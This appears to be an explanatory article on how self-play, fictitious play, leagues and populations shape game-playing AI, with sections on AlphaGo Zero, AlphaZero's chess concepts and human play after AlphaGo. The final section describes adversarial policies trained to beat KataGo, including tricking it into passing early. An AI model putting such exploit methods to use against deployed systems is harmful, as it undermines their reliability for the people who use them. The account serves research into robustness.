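# How self-play, leagues and populations make game-playing AI more or less human-like

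## Self-play, fictitious play, leagues and populations, and what counts as strange play

Self-play trains game-playing programs by having them play against themselves. Arthur Samuel used a form of it for his checkers program in the 1950s, and since the mid-2010s it has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and at several video games. Such programs often play in ways that experienced players find odd. Some of the odd moves turn out to be good and people start copying them, while others lose games that an ordinary club player would have won. Part of the oddity may come from the opponents a program meets in training, which are mostly versions of itself, and part from other features of its design, above all whether it learned anything from human games. Separating these causes requires fairly exact definitions of the ways of choosing opponents and of "strange" play.

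All these programs use reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a numerical reward (in a board game, often 1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and adjusts its policy so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In modern programs, the policy is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for every available action. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. An agent is a program that acts on a policy.

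The environment in a one-player game stays fixed while the agent learns, but in a two-player game it includes an opponent, which someone has to choose. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing schemes in a single framework, with a pool of policies and a matrix that has one row for each policy in training. In the simplest case, the row is an opponent distribution, which gives the probability that the policy will play against each of the others. Most of the schemes described here differ only in how they set this distribution.

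### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move one third of the time. The value of a game is the average payoff at equilibrium, which is zero here.

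A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best response earns against it. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2023), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the same quantity from the exploited player's side, as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/4. Rock averages zero and scissors averages -1/4, so paper is the best response and the exploitability is 1/4. Against a player who chooses each option a third of the time, every response averages zero, so the exploitability is 0.

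Strategies that beat each other in a circle, as these three do, are non-transitive. Real games combine these circles with differences in skill, where some ways of playing are simply better than others. A training scheme has to improve skill without just cycling through strategies that beat each other.

### Training against the latest copy, or against all of them

In self-play, an agent plays against its current self, and both sides receive the same policy update after each batch of games. In rock-paper-scissors, if each update finds the exact best response, an agent that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, without end. Its exploitability is 1 at every step. Actual training moves in small steps but can still cycle. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe self-play as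 quick to learn but liable to chase such cycles indefinitely.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George W. Brown introduced in 1951, changes one thing. Each player answers the average of everything the opponent has played so far, instead of the opponent's latest strategy. (In Brown's own version the players updated in turn and not simultaneously, a detail that Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, uses to simplify a convergence proof for one class of games.)

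Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out exactly how fictitious play runs in rock-paper-scissors when ties between best responses go to rock first and paper second. Both players open with 1 rock, then play 3 papers, 5 scissors, 7 rocks and 9 papers, with each run two moves longer than the last. The counts of rock, paper and scissors are 1, 3 and 5 after 9 rounds, and 280, 300 and 320 after 900. After 9*k*² rounds they are 3*k*² − 2*k*, 3*k*² and 3*k*² + 2*k*, and a best response to the average strategy gains 2/(9*k*) per game. This gain, the exploitability, is 0.22 after 9 rounds and 0.022 after 900, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cloud and colleagues plot the path of the averages, which spirals slowly in towards the equilibrium.

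Only the average improves in this way. In each round the player still makes one definite move, and round 900 ends a run of 59 scissors. An opponent who noticed the run could have played rock and won nearly all of those rounds. A developer who trains by fictitious play but releases only the latest policy loses the benefit of the average. To play the average, a program can pick one of its past versions at random before each game and use it for the whole game.

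### What the convergence theorem assumes

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that under Brown's procedure, the exploitability of both players' average strategies goes to zero in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This holds from any starting point and however the players break ties.

The restriction to two players with opposed interests matters because fictitious play does not converge in every game. In 1963, Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample, a two-player game with three actions each and payoffs that do not sum to zero, in which the process never settles. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists other classes of game in which it does converge, including games where all players share the same payoffs. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) notes that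 the classical results also assume the players know the payoff matrix. Those results further assume exact best responses, an average over the whole history, and unlimited time.

Fictitious play can take a very long time to converge. Robinson's argument gives an error bound that shrinks like *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) after *t* rounds, where *m* and *n* are the players' numbers of actions. With ten actions each, halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was much faster, *t*^(−1/2), as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which the rate is *t*^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for every whole number *k* ≥ 2, a game with (*k*+1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of *t*^(−1/*k*). In their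 76-action game, each halving takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but they were designed to be slow, and nobody has shown that Go or StarCraft resembles them.

Nobody can write out the full payoff matrix of a game like poker or Go, so a practical version of fictitious play has to learn from samples. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) replaced both halves of Brown's procedure with machine learning in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponents' average strategy. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded examples, approximates the agent's own average behaviour. This method, called fictitious self-play, trains an agent to beat a uniform mixture of past versions.

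Heinrich and colleagues rely on a version of the theorem with looser conditions. The responses can fall short of the best possible, provided the shortfall shrinks to zero. The weight of each new strategy in the average must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. Because the opponent changes little from one iteration to the next, reinforcement learning only has to improve the old reply slightly each time. If a reply falls ε short of the best possible, and a new strategy enters the average with weight α, the old reply falls at most ε + α(*R* − ε) short against the new average, where *R* is the range of payoffs. With a range of 2, a shortfall of 0.1 and a weight of 1/100, that bound is 0.119.

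A neural network trained on finitely many games need not meet these conditions. Its shortfall can level off above zero because the network is too small or because the agent never tries the reply that would win. The record of past play is also finite. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested a neural version on Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. It reached an exploitability of 0.06, and larger networks did better. When they replaced a memory that samples evenly from the agent's whole past with one that keeps only recent play, training diverged. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the neural method reaches equilibrium if the network's estimates of the value of each action converge to the optimal ones. Researchers can compute how far the result is from equilibrium in Leduc poker, but not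 in Go or StarCraft.

### Computed opponents and leagues

Self-play and fictitious play fix the opponent distribution in advance. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into something to calculate as training goes along. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles, runs like this:

1. Start a list of policies for each player, with a single policy that moves at random.
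2. Play the listed policies against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Calculate from the table a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Several older methods are special cases that differ in step 3. Putting equal weight on every frozen policy gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest one gives the endless loop from rock to paper to scissors. Another older method, double oracle, uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table as the weights. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium of a game with only rock and paper is to play paper, so it adds scissors next. The table now holds the full game, and its equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. Double oracle reaches this equilibrium in three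 steps, while fictitious play only approaches it. However, double oracle had to list every strategy in the game to get there, which is infeasible for Go.

Lanctot and colleagues also saw a problem with training only against equilibrium opponents. The resulting policy learns nothing about situations those opponents never bring about, so it is unprepared when an unfamiliar opponent does. They therefore gave every listed policy some minimum chance of being the opponent. They found a related problem in agents that learn side by side, each treating the others as part of the environment. These agents overfit to the partners they trained with. In cooperative games, this can take the form of arbitrary conventions that work only if the partner follows them too.

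A league is a pool of frozen and learning agents with different training goals. Some agents train to be strong against all opponents. Others, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in other agents and need not be strong in general. From time to time the system adds a frozen copy of each learner to the pool, so that the strong agents face the strategies the exploiters have found and have to learn to counter them. The best-known league is the one Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind built for AlphaStar, their StarCraft II program.

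Their method for drawing opponents from the pool is prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional, in the default setting, to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 1, an agent that beats three past versions in 95, 50 and 20 per cent of games will meet them in about 4, 37 and 59 per cent of its training games, whereas fictitious self-play would give each a third. PFSP is meant to waste fewer games on opponents the agent reliably beats and to correct weaknesses against particular opponents. Under uniform training, a policy that loses every game to one of a hundred past versions but beats the other ninety-nine still scores 99 per cent, so there is very little pressure to correct the weakness.

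### Two meanings of "population"

The word "population" has two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. Zhang and colleagues use "policy population" for the pool from which opponents come. In that sense, fictitious self-play has a population (the agent's past selves), and so does a league. In population-based training, the word refers to the many agents that train at once, each with its own settings, such as how large an update it makes after each batch or how much reward it gets for intermediate achievements. At intervals, the system compares the agents, replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, and slightly varies the copied settings, so the settings evolve over a long run.

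Population-based training and training against a pool of opponents can each be used without the other. Population-based training works for a one-player game with no opponents, and a single learner whose settings never change can train against a large pool of frozen opponents. The two can also be combined, as in the agents that learned Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, which trained against one another while their rewards evolved. If such agents turn out more robust or more human-like, the reason may be the variety of opponents or the evolved rewards, and examining the final agents alone is not enough to tell which.

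### Three senses of strange play

Strange play is play far from what people do. It comes in three forms that have little to do with each other.

The first is statistical distance. The simplest measure is the match rate, which is how often the agent picks the same move as the human in positions from human games. A finer measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the possible moves. If the agent plays move *x* with probability *a*(*x*) and people play it with probability *h*(*x*), the agent's divergence from people is the sum over all moves of *a*(*x*) · ln(*a*(*x*)/*h*(*x*)). It is zero when the two agree exactly, and infinite if the agent ever plays a move that people never play. Swapping *a* and *h* generally gives a different number.

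Strange play can also mean a new strategy, a plan or opening that strong players have not seen before. No formula measures this. Experts judge it by looking at the games and checking databases of recorded games, and their judgment goes out of date once people adopt the idea.

The remaining sense of strange play is the non-human blunder, a mistake that people easily avoid. Showing that a program makes one requires an opponent that wins by provoking the mistake and some sign that human players would not fall for it. In large games nobody can compute the exact best response, so researchers train an exploiter or invite the public to look for weaknesses. Berner and colleagues opened their Dota 2 program to all comers for four days partly for this purpose. A successful attack proves a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed search does not show that the program has no weakness. A high rating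 from ordinary matches is even weaker evidence of that, because most opponents play a few games and never search for weaknesses.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the measures' results can differ. Suppose a community of people plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and we compare three agents with that community. The divergences use natural logarithms.

| Agent | Match rate with people | KL divergence from people | Exploitability |
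|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the people's mixture | 37.5% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Plays one third each | 33.3% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Always plays rock | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |

The perfect imitator plays the way people do, but it can be exploited because it copies the community's preference for rock. The equilibrium player departs from human habit and can't be exploited. Match rate alone can be very misleading. Always-rock has the highest match rate of the three because it always plays the most common human move, yet it is the furthest from human play by KL divergence and the easiest to beat.

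Larger games leave even more room for play that is odd but sound, because many of them have more than one equilibrium. Moon gives a zero-sum game in which a player with two actions can choose the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 and be equally safe. If people usually play near one end of such a range and a trained agent plays near the other, the agent looks strange but has made no mistake. Moon also proves that, in zero-sum games where a player's equilibria fill a region like this and every one of them mixes all the actions, the fictitious-play average never settles on a single point if it starts outside the region.

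### Other sources of strangeness

Apart from its opponents, the largest influence on an agent's style is human data. A human anchor is any part of training that pulls an agent towards human behaviour. It may be a starting point, as when an agent first learns to imitate recorded games, or a KL penalty. This penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually one trained to imitate people. AlphaStar used both anchors as well as a league, so we can learn little about the effect of leagues alone from its resemblance to human players.

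Because winning is a rare and late signal, designers often add shaped rewards for intermediate achievements. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, earned rewards for achievements such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues set the amounts using their team's knowledge of the game. Human opinion therefore influenced the training, although the agent copied no human games. Hand-written scripts, rather than learning, determined the order in which the program's heroes bought items.

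Board-game programs usually add search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. With the same network, a program may blunder after a shallow search and play correctly after a deeper one. In real-time games, the interface also affects play. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step as arrays of numbers, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. Tactics that would be foolish for a human may be correct for a program that reacts faster than a hand can move. The network's architecture also limits what the agent can readily perceive. Two agents with the same opponents and rewards may misjudge different positions because their networks process the board differently.

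The best evidence on training opponents comes from experiments that train the same agent several times, changing only its opponents. Vinyals and colleagues ran such comparisons for AlphaStar in a simplified setting, with one map and one match-up, and separately tested human data, action limits, the camera view and the architecture. Berner and colleagues found it impractical to test OpenAI Five's design choices this thoroughly, and made some of them, including large ones, on preliminary evidence. Comparing OpenAI Five with AlphaStar can't isolate the effect of self-play or the league, because the two programs also differ in their human data, rewards, interface and game.

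## Go and chess learned by self-play alone: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a group comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals, started by imitating human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares the two in some detail, which makes Go a good game for studying the effect of human data. AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

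### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. It takes the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Monte Carlo tree search then improves on these estimates by running 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

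At each point on the path, the search picks the move whose average value so far plus a bonus is highest. The bonus is *c* · *P* · √*T* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and *T* is 100, a move with a probability of 40 per cent and 60 tries gets a bonus of 0.066, while an untried move with a probability of 1 per cent gets 0.1. In an even position, the search would pick the unlikely move, and would return to it often if it turned out well. The search can therefore find good moves that the network alone would almost never play.

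When the search ends, the number of tries each move received gives a new set of probabilities, and these usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own. They become the training target. The program plays a whole game in this way, choosing the moves for both sides, and records the search probabilities π for each position and the eventual result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

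(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value *v* towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities *p* towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets. Apart from the rules and a scoring method, the only knowledge of Go that the designers put in was that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.

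AlphaGo Zero always plays against itself, though not always using its latest version. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 per cent of them. The best version then plays both sides of the next 25,000 games. The network trains on the most recent 500,000 games, which cover up to twenty rounds of play by several past versions, but no training game sets one version against another. To vary the games, the program selects each of the first 30 moves with probability proportional to how often the search tried it, instead of always playing the most-tried move. Random noise also makes up a quarter of the move probabilities with which each search begins.

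### The results, and how far human data explains them

The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. That version had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours the new program played AlphaGo Lee under the time limits of that match and won 100–0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

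Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had suggested. Go has no hidden information or chance, so a perfect player never needs to randomise, which removes one reason for strategies to cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors. But the evidence for smooth progress is a curve of Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Because Elo gives each version a single number, it cannot show whether three versions beat each other in a circle. Elo also doesn't measure exploitability, and when researchers later trained attackers against KataGo, an open-source program of the same general kind, the attackers won.

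The AlphaGo versions come close to an experiment on the effect of human data, because DeepMind changed only some parts between versions. The ratings below come from a tournament played at five seconds per move, and AlphaGo Zero is the version trained for 40 days.

| Version | How training began | Hand-designed features and rollouts | Network | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Imitating human moves | Yes | Separate policy and value | 3,144 |
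| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Imitating human moves | Yes | Separate policy and value | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Imitating human moves | Yes | Combined, newer design | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Random play | No | Combined, newer design | 5,185 |

Rollouts are quick simulated games that a simpler policy plays to the end in order to judge a position.

The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, since AlphaGo Lee also had an older network. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same collection of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. These gains add up to most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different tournaments.

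Master is a much closer match to AlphaGo Zero. It had the same learning algorithm, search and network architecture, but also used human games, features and rollouts. Its defeat shows that a program can become the stronger player without those three things. It doesn't show that human games made Master weaker, because the features or rollouts could have done so instead, and the AlphaGo Zero that won had trained for 40 days with the larger network.

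AlphaGo Zero's results are good evidence of what self-play can achieve without human games. But none of these comparisons varied the training opponents, so they provide no evidence about whether training against past versions of itself or a league would have made its play more or less human.

### Predicting what a professional would play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate people, using amateur games from the KGS online server. They then measured how often each network's choice matched the move played in professional games. The human-trained network matched 54.3 per cent of moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3 per cent for a larger self-play network after 40 days. Yet with search added, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

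They take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The numbers alone are weak support for that. Predicting people's moves well includes predicting their mistakes, so a program that played in a human style but made fewer errors would also score lower. The gap in prediction accuracy is also small. A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, out of up to 362 options, and the stronger of the two self-play networks matched human moves more often. However, these figures are for the network alone, and the search often changes the move.

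Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better than the self-play networks at predicting who would win a professional game. This contradicts the errors they list, which are higher for the human-trained network (0.207) than for the self-play ones (0.177 and 0.180).

### Corner sequences and ladders

Three hours into its first training run, AlphaGo Zero greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive, and at 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights going on at once.

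Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner. Silver and colleagues picked five that are common in professional play and found that all five turned up during AlphaGo Zero's self-play. After 10 hours of training, the program's most frequent choice was a weak corner move. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner, which professionals also play often. Later the program found a new continuation of that invasion, unknown to human players, and eventually played it more often. In these sequences, its play moved towards human practice and then away from it, while the program got stronger throughout.

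A self-taught program can be very strong overall and still lack something that people consider elementary. AlphaGo Zero learned most of the advanced ideas of Go before it learned ladders, which human players meet in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move, and the chase succeeds unless a stone that helps the fleeing group lies in its path. One possible reason for the late learning is the network's architecture. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so connecting a threatened group to a stone on the far side of the board takes many layers, whereas a person can follow the diagonal by eye.

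### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program that had learned from people, played the most famous strange move in computer Go, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be very strong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The article suggests that such unconventional play probably came from learning through self-play with little or no reliance on human games.

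That description fits AlphaGo Zero better than the program that faced Lee. AlphaGo Lee's policy network began by imitating expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its value network learned from self-play, and its search could consider moves other than the policy network's top choices. So starting from human moves did not prevent it from finding a new strategy. AlphaGo Zero could not have made the 1 in 10,000 estimate, because it has no model of how people play.

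Master, which had also started from human games, provoked a similar reaction. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, who concluded after losing to Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside the chess program for concepts that people use. AlphaZero learned chess by nearly the same loop, with 800 simulations per move. It trained for a million steps and generated its games with the newest network, which the system reloaded every 1,000 steps without first requiring it to win a test match.

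McGrath and colleagues fed the network positions from human games and recorded the activity of each layer. For each chess concept they tested, they fitted a linear formula to predict it from one layer's activity. The concepts ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. From 64,000 training steps onwards, formulas fitted to the tenth layer or later explained over 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation. For many concepts, formulas using the network's activity predicted better than formulas using the raw board, which suggests that the network was computing something related to those concepts.

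Many of these concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps. At about the same time, the program went from choosing its opening moves almost evenly to playing recognisable openings, and the values it placed on the pieces settled close to those in chess manuals. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions. He found that the earliest version misjudged material and that later ones improved mostly in attack and king safety. Human beginners also learn about material first, so the program's order of learning was closer to a human's in chess than it was with ladders in Go.

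A formula that can read a concept from a network doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since the network may be computing something that is only correlated with it. Some human concepts were hard to find, particularly ones involving pawns. Others, such as threats, were easiest to read in the earlier layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level chess network. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre fell from as much as 85 per cent in early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper ones.

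AlphaZero's first moves in chess became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. White has 20 possible first moves, and AlphaZero began by giving them all equal weight. After a million steps in each of three separate runs, its preferences were about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight moves. Almost all of the 135 surviving human games from 1400 to 1800 begin with the king's pawn, and their first moves are only as varied as an even choice among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to between three and four. Noise in training keeps some weight on every move, so AlphaZero's figure probably overstates the variety in its actual play.

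Chance also affected which opening AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, Black's third move is usually a pawn move to a6 or a knight move to f6, known as the Berlin defence. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random seed. Two runs gave the pawn move a probability of 89 and 86 per cent, and the other two gave the Berlin 93 and 89 per cent. In theory the two moves are about equally good, but people long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. A player from before then would have found two of these programs conventional and the other two eccentric, although all four were trained with the same algorithm against the same kind of opponent. A later experiment deliberately trained AlphaZero players to differ from one another.

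### Teaching grandmasters something from AlphaZero

The formulas could only detect concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find others. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play chosen by AlphaZero's search with inferior lines it had rejected. They then looked for a small set of weights on the network's activity that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. They treated each such set as a candidate concept.

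Schut and colleagues next tested whether another player could learn each candidate concept from examples. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by checking whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from grandmaster games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

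A concept that passes the novelty test is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games, but it may still appear in human chess. The overall difference between the two sets of games was also fairly small. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched, grandmaster games produced activity in 7,857 independent dimensions and AlphaZero's games in 8,269, about 5 per cent more.

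Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

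All four improved. One went from solving 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, another from 4 to 7 of 12, a third from 3 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn in front of the king, and then brings the bishop back to the square the grandmaster chose. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues developing. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but combining them for a long-term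 advantage in such a position went against the principles that grandmasters normally follow.

It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the pupil network, which improved much less on random positions. The study had four participants and about 50 puzzles in each phase, so it shows little beyond the fact that strong players can learn to anticipate more of AlphaZero's choices.

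### Human play after AlphaGo

A match rate compares a program with the players of a particular time. The professional games behind AlphaGo Zero's 49 per cent all date from before its publication. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the moves of a program much like AlphaGo Zero. People's moves agreed with the program's more and more often over that period, and agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The rise before 2017 can't be due to people copying the program, and presumably reflects players getting better. Whatever the cause, the same program looks more human-like when measured against more recent games.

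There is reasonable evidence that access to AI caused some of the recent change. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of Go moves fairly stable until a free neural-network program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off two points higher in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues found that players who had no access to the program during their service in the Korean army did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Army life may have held them back in other ways too, but this comparison is much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after one. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that moves became more novel after AI arrived, and that the increase in novelty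 went along with better decisions.

However, the first few moves changed only modestly. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. Opening variety had fallen to its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately when the new programs arrived, and the mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Young Japanese professionals had changed the openings far more in the early 1930s.

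Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of a game, where eight combinations account for 90 per cent of play. The result is consistent with that of Shin and colleagues if most of the new ideas come later, within familiar openings, as AlphaGo Zero's new continuation of the 3-3 invasion did. A map of the first 50 moves supports this, since existing groups of openings spread out a little in the AI era but no new group formed.

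Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening and measured how many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point, then added stones at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. From these links they calculated a single number for each position, called strategic tension. A high value means that one move can affect the fate of several areas at once.

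Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed high. Since 2016, it has been close to the level in games by Leela Zero, an open-source neural-network program, though Leela Zero's is slightly higher in the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to professionals learning from AI, first from the search programs of the late 2000s and then from AlphaGo. But the rise started about eight years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and the researchers did not compare players with and without access to the programs, so the timing alone can't show what caused it.

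Beginners' games and random play have even more tension, so high tension alone is not a sign of strength. Professionals also did not adopt every habit of the machines. In a mixed group of tournament programs, moves tended to be farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than in human games. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures.

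## Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs: the attacks on KataGo

The most thorough search for weaknesses that Elo ratings miss targeted KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns by self-play in a training loop much like AlphaZero's, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when it was first attacked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo.

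### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacking program, or adversary, has the same kind of network as KataGo and a similar search. It plays every training game against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own moves. In a league, it would be called an exploiter. A program trained by self-play can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is itself. The adversary instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and its own network for its own moves. The attacker therefore has to be able to run KataGo's network but doesn't need to see its weights.

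An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game to a strong victim and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo, moved it to later versions as its win rate rose, and then gradually gave the victim more search. They measure search in visits, the simulations a program runs before each move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and passed. The adversary then passed too, and under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. This attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's network without search, but it worked only when KataGo used little or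 no search.

A hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing early defeated this adversary completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, which produced a far more serious attack. This training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), about 14 per cent of what they estimated for KataGo's own training.

### The cyclic attack on the board

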